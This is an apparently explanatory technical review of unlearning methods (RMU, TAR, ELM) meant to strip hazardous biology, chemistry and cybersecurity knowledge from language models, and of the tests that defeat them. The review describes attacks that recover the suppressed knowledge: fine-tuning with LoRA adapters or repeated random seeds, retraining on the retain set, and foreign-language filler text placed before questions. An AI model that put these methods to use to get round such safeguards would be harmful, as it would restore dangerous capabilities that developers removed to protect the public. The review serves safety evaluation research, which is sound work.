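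This finding is experimental and does not prove that entropy must work better, but the two-token example shows one advantage of maximising it. A model that predicts (0.01, 0.99) when the first token is correct has a cross-entropy of 4.6, far above the 0.693 of a pure guess, so a developer who maximises cross-entropy would count it as a success. But the model is almost certain of the wrong answer, so its entropy is only 0.056, and anyone who noticed the pattern could find the right answer by picking the other token. Maximising entropy pushes the model away from such predictions and toward guessing.

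### Results on Llama-3-8B-Instruct

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR with 26 fine-tuning attacks and the chemistry and cybersecurity versions with 24 each. The attacks typically lasted 500 steps, almost eight times as long as the simulated ones. The attacks differed in their training text, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and learning rate, which sets the size of those changes. Most attacks trained all the weights, and two in each set trained LoRA adapters.

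The table shows WMDP accuracy in percent before the attacks and the average accuracy after them. The last column shows MMLU accuracy before the attacks, excluding subjects related to the removed topic, for the biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions, in that order.

| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | Retained subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70.5 | 47.8 | 46.4 | 67.3 / 68.2 / 68.2 |
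| RMU | 31.2 → 64.9 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 65.8 / 67.6 / 66.8 |
| Entropy without simulated attacks | 33.2 → 65.8 | 50.0 → 45.7 | 28.7 → 41.7 | 65.0 / 67.5 / 66.5 |
| MLAC, adapted | 31.2 → 50.6 | 29.9 → 33.6 | 26.6 → 35.1 | 49.1 / 47.8 / 36.0 |
| TAR | 28.1 → 35.2 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 54.7 / 56.5 / 60.7 |

On biology, the attacks recovered 86% of what RMU had removed and 17% of what TAR had removed. The figures were 75% and 22% on cybersecurity, and 91% and zero on chemistry. Tamirisa and colleagues tuned RMU less systematically than the other comparison methods, but poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, because RMU and TAR had similar scores on biology and chemistry before the attacks.

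Maximising entropy on the forget set without simulating attacks gave almost no protection on biology, so the simulated attacks are essential to TAR's result, as is the choice of loss.

TAR damages general knowledge much more than RMU does. It lowered accuracy on retained subjects by 12.6 points in the biology version, 11.7 in the chemistry version and 7.5 in the cybersecurity version, an average of 10.6. RMU lowered it by between 0.6 and 1.5 points. The biology version of TAR lost about 30% of the original model's lead over random guessing on these subjects. Random Mapping alone accounts for a drop of 7.6 points.

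A developer can reduce the damage by lowering λ, but this gives less protection. With λ at 1, the biology version scored 62.5% on retained subjects, and its average WMDP score after the attacks was 39.9%. Raising λ to 4 lowered that WMDP score by 4.7 points and general knowledge by 7.8 points, though none of these scores measures fluency.

People who download open weights often want to fine-tune them for harmless purposes, and Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether TAR prevents this. They trained the biology version on economics texts, which raised its score on MMLU's economics subjects from 59.7% to 64.7%. Its WMDP biology score rose from 28.1% to 30.1%, which is a small enough change to be chance. The chemistry version also improved by 4.2 points at economics and recovered no chemistry knowledge.

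They also built a refusal version, using a loss that is low when the attacked model still favors refusing over giving a harmful answer. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the standard model. However, the refusal version's MT-Bench grade fell from 8.1 to 6.3, and before any fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded more often on it than on the standard model.

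### What the averages hide

The average of 35.2% for biology combines attacks that failed completely with attacks that almost completely succeeded. Tamirisa and colleagues report the result of each attack, itself an average over three runs:

| WMDP biology accuracy after the attack | Number of attacks on TAR |
|---|---|
| 24% to 30% | 18 |
| 43% to 44% | 2 |
| 52% to 68% | 6 |

The two most successful attacks both trained a LoRA adapter. The first reached 68%, a recovered share of 94%, and the second reached 62%. The other four attacks above 50% used learning rates or learning-rate schedules that the simulated attacks had not included.

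An attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work, so the worst result matters more than the average. The average also depends on how many variations of each attack the testers include. Twenty of the 26 biology attacks used the same training text, and only two used LoRA. If half of the attacks had used LoRA, TAR's average would have been much higher.

But the choice of attack matters against TAR, whereas even the least successful of the 26 attacks on RMU raised biology accuracy to 54%. TAR also held up better in the other two domains, where no attack raised accuracy above 38% on chemistry or 36% on cybersecurity. Those results are still about halfway back to the original model's scores, which were much lower in these domains than in biology.

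Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's robustness varied for LoRA and for some unfamiliar learning rates, and they argue that developers can patch such gaps. An earlier version of TAR had failed against attacks that combined training on the forget and retain sets. After they added a 64-step attack of this kind to the simulations, accuracy after the full-length versions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%.

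This is good evidence that a developer can fix a known weakness. It doesn't show how many other weaknesses remain, and a developer can't patch copies already downloaded. TAR also simulates only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test for open weights, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources.

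A low score after an attack also doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Tamirisa and colleagues report that when an attack failed to restore the hazardous knowledge, the model's accuracy on retained subjects was also low. The fine-tuning had damaged the whole model. They consider this acceptable because keeping the model working is the attacker's job. But an honest user whose training data happened to include forget-set material could end up with a damaged model too.

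The effect is easier to see in their test of TAR without the first stage. This model scored 47.3% on the biology questions before the attacks and an average of 35.5% after them, even though most of the attacks trained it on biology text. If the model could answer questions before an attack but not afterwards, the attack must have disrupted knowledge that was still there.

### The re-evaluation by Qi and colleagues

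*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google, is the most thorough independent check. The researchers tested the biology version of TAR that TAR's developers released, along with a different method for protecting refusals. They used only fine-tuning attacks, the type that TAR is meant to resist.

Qi and colleagues began by repeating three of the original tests with the original code. The first version of the TAR paper reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples. The results varied widely. The paper's figures fell within the range of results, but the best of the five runs exceeded 60% for all three attacks, close to the original model's accuracy.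 An attacker could therefore defeat the safeguard by repeating a failed attack a few times.

Ordinary differences in training software and settings also changed the outcome, and some made recovery much more reliable. In the attacks that failed, the first few steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, and the loss rose sharply. Qi and colleagues suspect that the resulting weight changes were so large that they broke the model. When the early steps were more stable, the loss fell smoothly and the knowledge came back.

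This explanation fits Tamirisa and colleagues' own results, such as the low scores on retained subjects after failed attacks. TAR therefore seems to protect the knowledge mainly by making the model hard to train. That could still slow down an attacker who doesn't know why the training fails, but it offers little protection against one who does.

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on its retain set, the text it was meant to remember, and the model recovered most of its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They argue that training on unrelated text can't restore knowledge a model has lost, and conclude that TAR had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

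This result calls for some caution because the retain set may have included texts relevant to the questions. It consisted of biology texts that a language model had labelled as not being about cellular biology. But these texts seem unlikely to have taught the model most of the benchmark's expert knowledge from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues had tried two attacks that used only retain-set text, and the biology score was 24% after each. The same type of training data can therefore produce no recovery or nearly full recovery, depending on how the training is run.

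In their re-evaluation, Qi and colleagues compare a safeguard to a burglar-resistant safe. A safe may be certified to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to know even though nobody claims the safe is unbreakable. They want developers to specify in the same way what attacks a safeguard can withstand, and to test it against the strongest attack within those limits. They accept that TAR may still make some attacks harder.

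### The retrained models

The exchange led Tamirisa and colleagues to correct two mistakes and retrain their models. One of their retain datasets had contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so training meant to protect general abilities had also protected some of the knowledge they wanted to remove. As a result, presenting the WMDP questions in a different format raised the first released model's biology accuracy from about 25% to more than 45%. Qi and colleagues confirmed that this no longer happened after retraining on the cleaned data.

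The other mistake was that the software that shuffles the training examples ignored the researchers' random seeds. The test attacks therefore presented their examples in orders that had already occurred during TAR's training, which made the original tests easier than they appeared. Once Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the problem, they too found that the results of 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run, but they report that the protection remained consistent for 500 steps in nearly all of their attacks.

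The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The revised version accordingly reduces this to hundreds of steps. The results in the tables above come from the revised version.

Retraining did not solve the main problem. Qi and colleagues ran their fine-tuning tests on the retrained model, so their results already reflect the corrections. They also found that the model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions, performed notably worse when tested on a wider range of tasks than the original paper covered, and complied with some harmful requests that the original Llama model refused.

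The two groups largely agree about what happens at 1,000 steps but differ mainly over how useful a 500-step guarantee is. A 1,000-step attack takes about twice as much compute as a 500-step one, which is still a tiny fraction of the compute used in the original training, so an attacker who can run 500 steps can probably run 1,000.

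## ELM: teaching the model to answer as a novice

Gandikota and colleagues designed ELM to replace a model's unwanted predictions about a removed topic with the ones a person without that knowledge would make. RMU steers a model toward random activations and TAR toward random guesses, so neither teaches it to write sensibly about the topic.

The ELM paper sets three requirements for unlearning. *Innocence* means that the knowledge is gone, so a tester can't recover it by prompting the model or reading its activations. *Specificity* means that unrelated abilities survive. *Seamlessness* means that the model still writes fluent text about the removed topic, so its answers don't show that anything was removed. RMU fails the third requirement because models trained with it produce obvious gibberish on the removed topic.

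### Using the model as a classifier

ELM uses the original model to describe how a novice writes. A language model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so starting with a sentence that presents the writer as an expert on viruses makes technical terms more probable, while presenting the writer as a novice makes vaguer words more probable. The developer can also replace the novice with an expert in a harmless related field.

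Comparing the two predictions turns the model into a classifier of text, so there is no need to train a separate one. Suppose the model gives a short passage a probability of 0.004 after the expert prefix and 0.001 after the novice prefix. If an expert and a novice were equally likely to have written the passage, the probability that an expert wrote it is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.001), or 80%.

In general, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a text X comes from a novice:

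**P(novice | X) = P(X | novice) × P(novice) ÷ P(X)**

The same rule holds for an expert. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels P(X):

**P(novice | X) ÷ P(expert | X) = constant × P(X | novice) ÷ P(X | expert)**

The constant is the ratio of novices to experts before anyone has seen the text, so it is the same for every text. ELM multiplies the original model's probability by this ratio, raised to a power η (eta) that the developer chooses:

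**target(X) ∝ P(X) × [P(X | novice) ÷ P(X | expert)]^η**

The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results to add up to one, which removes the constant. When η is zero, the target is the original model. As η grows, the target moves toward text that a novice is more likely to write than an expert is.

In practice the program applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation because rescaling at every token doesn't give quite the same result as rescaling once over all possible texts. Gandikota and colleagues took the idea from image generators, where a similar comparison of predictions steers a picture toward or away from a description.

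### A worked example

Suppose the next token can be either a technical term or a vague word, and η is 1.

| | Technical term | Vague word |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Novice prediction | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Expert prediction | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Novice ÷ expert | 0.375 | 3.5 |
| Original × ratio | 0.225 | 1.4 |
| Target, after rescaling | 0.14 | 0.86 |

The target gives the technical term a probability of 0.14, which is lower than the novice's 0.3. ELM moves the prediction in the direction from expert to novice and can go past the novice's prediction instead of copying it.

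A large η makes the overshoot extreme. With η at 1, a third token with an original probability of only 0.001 and a novice-to-expert ratio of 4 would get about 0.2% of the target probability. With η at 500, the value that Gandikota and colleagues settled on, it would get almost all of it, because its ratio is slightly higher than the vague word's 3.5. Taken literally, the formula then depends very little on how plausible a token originally was, which may be one reason why smaller models need separate training to stay fluent.

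### The three losses

The program computes the target from a frozen copy of the original model. The model being trained sees the same text without the prefix and learns to reproduce the target, so it should answer as a novice whatever role a user assigns it.

The losses use cross-entropy, this time between two whole predictions: the negative logarithm of the new model's probability for each token, averaged with the target's probabilities as weights. In the two-token example it starts at 0.86, when the new model still predicts (0.6, 0.4), and falls to 0.40 when its prediction matches the target. ELM adds up three such losses:

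**erase loss = cross-entropy between the target and the new prediction, on the forget set**

**retain loss = cross-entropy between the original and the new prediction, on the retain set**

**fluency loss = cross-entropy between the target and the new prediction, on generated text**

**total loss = λ₁ × erase loss + λ₂ × retain loss + λ₃ × fluency loss**

ELM's retain loss compares only predictions, whereas RMU's compares activations. Training with ELM can therefore change the activations on ordinary text as long as the output stays the same.

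The erase loss trains the model on forget-set texts, which experts wrote, but a deployed model has to continue its own writing. The fluency loss covers this case. ELM gives the original model a prompt from the forget set and generates a continuation by drawing each token from the target distribution. It then trains the new model on the prompt and continuation together, but counts the loss only on the generated tokens so that the model doesn't learn to produce the prompt's expert content.

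Before generating the continuation, Gandikota and colleagues also add a standard remark that the topic is harmful and that a more cheerful one would be better. As a result, several of their sample answers comment on the danger and change the subject. A real novice wouldn't know that an obscure technical question was dangerous, and a reader can easily tell from such an answer that someone has trained the model to avoid the topic. This part of ELM is close to refusal training and fits poorly with the aim of seamlessness, although the developer can change the remark.

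### Why ELM trains small adapters on early layers

ELM trains its LoRA adapters on the attention and feed-forward parts of four early layers, 4 to 7. Earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and Gandikota and colleagues found that early layers worked better than late ones. The adapters have a rank of 4, so each can shift a layer's output in only four independent directions, which limits how much else it can disturb.

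Their comparison on Zephyr-7B supports training adapters instead of all the weights in the chosen layers. Training all the weights reduced biology accuracy to 25.4%, compared with 29.7% for adapters, but it also reduced MMLU accuracy from 58.5% to 45.2% and the MT-Bench grade from 7.3 to 3.4. With adapters, MMLU accuracy was 56.6% and the MT-Bench grade was 7.1. Adapters of higher rank did no better.

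### Results on six models

Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 texts of up to 700 characters from the WMDP forget set for the biology version and 1,000 for cybersecurity. They tested ELM on more and much larger models than Tamirisa and colleagues used for TAR. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the last two columns. Perplexity is measured with Llama-3.1-8B on free-form answers to WMDP questions.

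| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 | 7.3 → 7.1 | 6.0 → 10.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 | 3.2 → 3.7 | 10.5 → 15.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 | 5.6 → 4.8 | 9.1 → 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 | 7.8 → 7.7 | 3.6 → 7.4 |
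| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 | 7.6 → 7.2 | 2.8 → 4.8 |

On biology, ELM removed between 82% and 91% of each model's lead over random guessing, about the same share as RMU removed in Li and colleagues' tests on other models. Gandikota and colleagues call the scores after unlearning near-random. That is fair for cybersecurity, but on biology all six models still score above the range that guessing would usually produce. The two largest models started with the highest scores and ended up close to the small Llama models, losing about 2.5 points on MMLU. The fluency loss was hardly necessary for these two models. Without it, Llama-3-70B did slightly better on both measures, scoring 32.1% on biology with a perplexity of 4.3.

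The perplexity figures are harder to interpret. On Zephyr-7B, ELM's 10.9 is clearly better than the 24.8 that Gandikota and colleagues measured for RMU. But on Llama-3-8B, perplexity after unlearning was half that of the original model, which probably doesn't mean the writing had improved. On both small Llama models, RMU's text had lower perplexity than ELM's, but RMU had left much of the knowledge in place in those runs.

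The sample answers show behaviour that the benchmark scores don't measure. Asked about a viral protein, the ELM model drifted to computer viruses and then to video games. Asked about reverse genetics, it produced a list of inspirational quotations with doubtful attributions. The sentences are mostly grammatical, unlike RMU's, but they don't answer the questions, and Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that the output sometimes lacks meaning or relevance. On harmless questions, the answers were generally close to the original model's, although one about the moons of Mars mistakenly gave in miles a distance that the original model had given in kilometres. This single error could be chance, and it would not show up in benchmark averages.

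### What each loss contributes

Gandikota and colleagues removed the losses from the Zephyr-7B version one at a time. In another run they kept the erase loss but replaced its novice-based target with random numbers.

| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 7.1 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
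| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 1.2 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 6.6 | 29.8 |
| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 7.0 | 10.9 |

The most informative run omitted the erase loss. It still trained the model to continue prompts about the topic with innocent text, but the model's biology score didn't fall. Teaching a model to write like a novice is therefore not enough to make it answer multiple-choice questions like one. A developer who judged the unlearning only by free-form answers could miss this.

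Training without the retain loss removed all of the model's knowledge, and its MMLU score fell to chance. Training without the fluency loss removed slightly more knowledge than the full version did, but the model then produced unusable text on the topic. The fluency loss weakens unlearning more on Llama-3-8B. In a separate set of runs on that model, removing the fluency loss lowered biology accuracy from 37% to 28% but raised perplexity from 7.9 to 22.3.

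The random target worked on cybersecurity but barely on biology. This suggests the comparison between novice and expert matters, at least for the subject the model knows better. The result doesn't contradict RMU's success with random vectors, because RMU randomises the model's activations, while this test randomised the predictions the model had to match.

### Harry Potter

Gandikota and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B Chat, using 3,000 passages from the novels. They compared ELM with RMU and with Who's Harry Potter, an older method built for these books, and measured knowledge with a four-choice quiz.

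| Method | Harry Potter quiz | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 66.4 | 47.0 | 3.6 |
| RMU | 51.0 | 44.2 | 3.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 58.6 | 43.1 | 3.4 |
| ELM | 38.3 | 45.3 | 3.4 |

ELM did best, but its score of 38.3% is still far above chance. It removed about two thirds of the model's lead over guessing, a smaller share than on biology. The older method's model wrote fluently about other things but still answered most of the quiz correctly, which shows again how misleading fluent text can be. The RMU result is less reliable. Gandikota and colleagues trained RMU on different Harry Potter text because it did much worse on the text they used for ELM, and they say a more thorough search for settings might change the result.

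### Searching for prompts that bring the knowledge back

Gandikota and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' automated search for a string of characters that gets the model to answer. The search succeeded against the original models within 200 steps but had not succeeded against the ELM models after more than 5,000. A second search method, which doesn't calculate how each character affects the output, also failed in the example they give.

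This is encouraging but doesn't set ELM apart from RMU, which also produced only nonsense in the same test. The failure of an automated search also doesn't rule out simpler ways of recovering the knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) reports that one kind of changed prompt raised an ELM model's biology accuracy from 32.5% to 54.7%. Gandikota and colleagues found almost no trace of the right answers when they probed the activations, but part of the biology knowledge came back when they fine-tuned the model.

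### Stated limits

ELM damages knowledge close to the removed topic. Gandikota and colleagues compared scores on related MMLU subjects and found that ELM and RMU caused similar losses. They call the damage slight in their results and noticeable in their limitations. So even with its more specific target, ELM still doesn't cleanly separate hazardous virology from introductory virology. The researchers also leave open whether ELM can remove a subject that is closely related to others.

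ELM's forget set, prefixes and test questions were all in English, so the scores don't show whether a multilingual model has also lost the knowledge in other languages.

### Does ELM beat RMU on Llama-3?

Gandikota and colleagues report that ELM did much better than RMU on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their RMU model still answered 46.2% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 32.2% for ELM, and it had also lost more general knowledge. But Tamirisa and colleagues got a much lower biology score when they applied RMU to the same model as a comparison for TAR. So did Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), who compared eight unlearning methods in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*.

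| Who applied RMU | WMDP biology | Share of the lead over guessing removed | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandikota and colleagues | 71.3 → 46.2 | 54% | 63.7 → 56.5 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 70.5 → 31.2 | 86% | 67.3 → 65.8 |
| Che and colleagues | 70 → 26 | 98% | 64 → 59 |

The general-knowledge scores aren't fully comparable, because Tamirisa and colleagues left out MMLU subjects related to biology. But on the biology questions, ELM's 32.2% is no better than the RMU result from either of the other groups, so its 14-point advantage comes mostly from being compared with a weak version of RMU.

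RMU's settings may explain why it was weak. Gandikota and colleagues tried different layers, learning rates and weights for the retain loss, but always kept the target length c at 6.5. Li and colleagues had used that value for Zephyr-7B, but used 300 for larger models. Gandikota and colleagues also searched for settings only on the base version of Llama-3-8B and reused the best ones for the Instruct version. Che and colleagues set c to 20 and gave the retain loss a weight of 90 instead of 1,200, and both changes favour forgetting. Dang and colleagues found that RMU stops working when activations are already longer than c. This could be part of the explanation, but nobody has checked it for Gandikota and colleagues' runs.

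An ordinary explanation is that researchers spend most of their effort on the method they are developing and stop tuning the others once they have a plausible result. Lack of familiarity with RMU is not an obvious one, because the ELM paper's reference list names Samuel Marks, who co-wrote ELM, as a co-author of the RMU paper.

Some of the gap may still come from RMU itself. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) found noticeable losses in general ability in almost every case it tested, including RMU on a Llama model. The main exception was RMU on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP material. Atil and colleagues also got no net benefit from RMU on Llama-3.1-8B. By contrast, Gandikota and colleagues report using the same rank, η and layers for ELM throughout their main experiments. A method that works on a new model without a long search for settings is useful to a developer, but comparing the best scores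 does not test for that convenience.

The fairest comparison in the ELM paper is on Zephyr-7B, because Gandikota and colleagues used the model that RMU's developers had tuned and released. The two methods score almost the same, with 29.7% for ELM and 30.5% for RMU on biology, 27.2% and 27.3% on cybersecurity, and 56.6% and 57.5% on MMLU. They differ much only in perplexity on the removed topic, where ELM does better.

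Che and colleagues tuned both methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found a similar pattern. They saved eight versions of each model during training and kept the one that best balanced forgetting and general ability. ELM scored 24% on biology and RMU 26%, a difference well within chance, and both scored 59% on MMLU. ELM scored 7.6 on MT-Bench and RMU 6.8. RMU did better on AGIEval, another multiple-choice test of general ability, scoring 42% to ELM's 37%. Rohit Gandikota, ELM's lead author, was a member of this team, so ELM may have had more expert tuning. Even so, the results support a narrower claim than the original one: ELM writes better than RMU after unlearning, but it doesn't forget more.

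A poorly tuned comparison method can also remove knowledge that the model should keep. In Gandikota and colleagues' runs on Mistral-7B, RMU lowered the biology score to 33.5% but also cut MMLU from 59.7% to 27.1%. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that RMU reduced MMLU from 57.7% to 23.0% on a model whose starting scores were close to Zephyr-7B's. When Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, MMLU fell by one point. A competitor's result for a method is best read as a minimum for how well that method can perform.

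## Tests that change only the prompt

The automated prompt searches in the RMU and ELM papers covered only a few questions. Yeonwoo Jang and three colleagues ran a much broader test in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They put the WMDP biology questions to models unlearned with eight methods, including RMU, TAR and ELM.

In some tests, a language model rewrote each question as a conversation or a poem, replaced its technical terms with everyday words or variables, or translated it. Other tests put irrelevant filler text before the unchanged question. Another test showed the unlearned model five answered questions first, which did not help against either RMU or ELM.

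Jang and colleagues prepared these prompts in advance and did not adjust them in response to a model's answers. A low score therefore means that simple changes failed, and a determined attacker might still do better. (Che and colleagues did use optimised prompts, alongside their fine-tuning tests.)

### Two ways to score an answer

The first score uses the answer the model writes. If the next token is exactly A, B, C or D, the program checks whether it is right. Anything else, such as a refusal, an explanation or gibberish, has the wrong format. The second score, called the letter score, is the usual way to score WMDP. It takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer, even if the model would write something else.

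Suppose the right answer is B. The model gives a probability of 0.40 to the word "The", 0.25 to B, 0.15 to A, 0.12 to C and 0.08 to D. It writes "The", which is not a valid answer, but the letter score counts the question as correct because B is the most probable of the four letters. Scoring only the written answer can therefore underestimate how much knowledge remains in a model that has stopped answering in the right format.

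The written score also depends on how the tester counts invalid answers. On the unchanged questions, the RMU version of Zephyr-7B wrote a valid letter 36.9% of the time, and 38.7% of those letters were correct. If invalid answers count as wrong, the model scores 14.3%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. If each invalid answer gets 25% credit, the model scores 30.1%, almost the same as its letter score of 30.2%. Jang and colleagues use the first rule in their tables and the second in their main chart.

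### Filler text and ELM

One filler text in a language other than English brought back much of the knowledge that ELM was supposed to have removed. On Zephyr-7B, it raised the share of correct written answers from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. It therefore recovered about 75% of the accuracy lost to unlearning.

The table gives letter scores in percent for the same filler text. The original score for Zephyr-7B comes from Jang and colleagues, the one for TAR from Tamirisa and colleagues, and the rest from Gandikota and colleagues.

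| Method | Model | Original | Plain question | With filler text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | Zephyr-7B | 66.5 | 30.2 | 55.1 | 69% |
| ELM | Mistral-7B | 67.6 | 28.9 | 47.2 | 47% |
| ELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 | 33.0 | 53.7 | 54% |
| ELM | Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 34.5 | 59.2 | 67% |
| RMU | Zephyr-7B | 66.5 | 30.7 | 30.1 | −2% |
| RMU | Llama-3-8B | 71.2 | 27.7 | 28.0 | 1% |
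| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.5 | 27.8 | 30.3 | 6% |

With more than 1,200 questions, chance can't explain ELM's gains of 18 to 25 points, but it could easily explain the changes for RMU and TAR. The shares for ELM may even be too low, because they assume that the original models would score as well with the filler text as without it. Jang and colleagues don't tabulate that comparison. If the filler text lowers the original models' scores too, the ELM models came closer to matching them than the table suggests.

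The filler text contains no biology, so the ELM models can't have learned the answers from it. They also can't have gained by answering only the easy questions, because the Zephyr-7B version gave a valid letter 98.7% of the time. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, so this is about as clear a case of suppression by ELM as a prompt test can provide.

It is less clear why the filler text works. Jang and colleagues suggest that how the model splits the text into tokens might disrupt the suppression, but they leave this for future work. Another possibility is that ELM's training covered too few contexts. The training texts were short and in English, so the model was never trained to suppress biology after a long stretch of unrelated foreign text. English filler also raised the ELM letter scores, but only by two to seven points, so the extra length can't explain most of the effect.

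Translating the whole question into the language of the filler text left the Zephyr-7B version at 29%. If English-only training were the whole problem, translation should have helped too. But without the original model's scores on the translated questions, we can't tell whether the suppression carries over to that language or Zephyr-7B understood it too poorly to answer biology questions even before unlearning.

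One row of the published results for ELM contains an error. For the unchanged questions, it lists an overall written score of 18.3%, but it also lists 94.0% of answers as valid and 30.5% of those as correct, which would make the score about 29%. Every other entry in the row matches the one for questions translated into Vietnamese, so somebody probably copied them by mistake. The starting point of about 30% is still reasonable because a separate table gives a letter score of 30.2%, but the share of valid answers to unchanged questions is uncertain.

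The letter scores in the two tables for this model also differ by as much as 4.6 points for the same kind of prompt. This hardly affects a gain of 25 points, but it makes comparisons between the less effective prompts unreliable. Rewriting the questions as conversations had a moderate effect that is worth checking. It raised the ELM version of Llama-3-8B from 34.5% to 44.4%, while the Instruct version gained less than two points.

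### The other methods and the cost to general knowledge

Jang and colleagues also tested eight Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, one for each of the eight methods. Besides RMU, TAR and ELM, the methods include Gradient Difference, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, and RMU with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during training to make the result more robust. The other three are PullBack & proJect, Representation Rerouting and Representation Noising. The scores below are letter scores in percent, except those for tinyMMLU.

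| Method | Plain question | With the filler text | Highest of ten changes | tinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 32.5 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 27.3 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 53.3 |
| TAR | 27.1 | 31.0 | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 30.0 | 27.7 | 31.7 | 50.1 |
| PullBack & proJect | 32.3 | 32.2 | 35.2 | 61.2 |
| Representation Rerouting | 32.4 | 32.3 | 32.7 | 58.5 |
| Gradient Difference | 27.4 | 24.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 |
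| Representation Noising | 25.3 | 24.7 | 26.8 | 37.2 |

Only ELM changed much in these tests. But some of the methods that changed little had also removed much of the model's general knowledge. Representation Noising removed the most, leaving a tinyMMLU score only 12 points above guessing. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues trained scored 47.4% on tinyMMLU, and Jang and colleagues accept that TAR's robustness may come partly from its loss of general knowledge.

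They group RMU with the methods that preserve general abilities, and RMU with latent adversarial training with those that don't. In this set of models the two differ by about three points on a test of 100 questions, which is too little to justify separating them. PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting are better evidence that a method can resist these prompts without a large general loss, though both still scored above the level of guessing on the plain questions.

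Jang and colleagues also conclude that the effectiveness of unlearning varies little between model families. Their tests support this only for ELM, the one method they tested in all three families. They tested RMU on Zephyr-7B and Llama-3, and TAR only on Llama-3. RMU's results on ordinary tests depend heavily on the model and the settings, so its resistance to changed prompts may vary as well.

### What RMU's missing letters mean

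When the RMU version of Zephyr-7B answered with a valid letter, it was right about 39% of the time, well above chance. RMU might have left knowledge in the model and mostly prevented it from answering. If so, a tester who could get the model to write valid letters again would recover that knowledge.

The letter score uses whichever of the four letters the model gave the highest probability to, so it should find a correct answer even if the model wrote something else. On the questions that didn't get a valid answer, that letter was right 25.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Depending on the prompt, the model gave valid letters between 23% and 52% of the time, but its letter score stayed between 27% and 33%, so prompts that produced more valid answers did not produce many more correct ones.

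The 39% could instead reflect which questions the model still answers. The model may stay coherent enough to answer with a letter when a question doesn't closely resemble the forget set, and such questions may also be easier or depend on knowledge that RMU never targeted. In that case the model would do better on the questions it answers even if RMU had removed everything in the forget set.

*SHRED* (2026), which introduces another unlearning method, partly supports this. It reports a search of the WMDP forget texts for long keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. Some questions therefore depend on knowledge from outside the forget set. The check is crude, though, and doesn't show that these are the questions the RMU model still answers correctly.

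Scoring the original model on the same questions would test this directly. If it got 67% of them right, as it does overall, they would be no easier than the rest. If it got 85%, selection would explain part of the difference. Jang and colleagues don't report that score. In any case, the amount of knowledge involved is small, since a score of 38.7% on 36.9% of the questions adds about five points to the overall score, compared with the original model's lead of 41.5 points over guessing.

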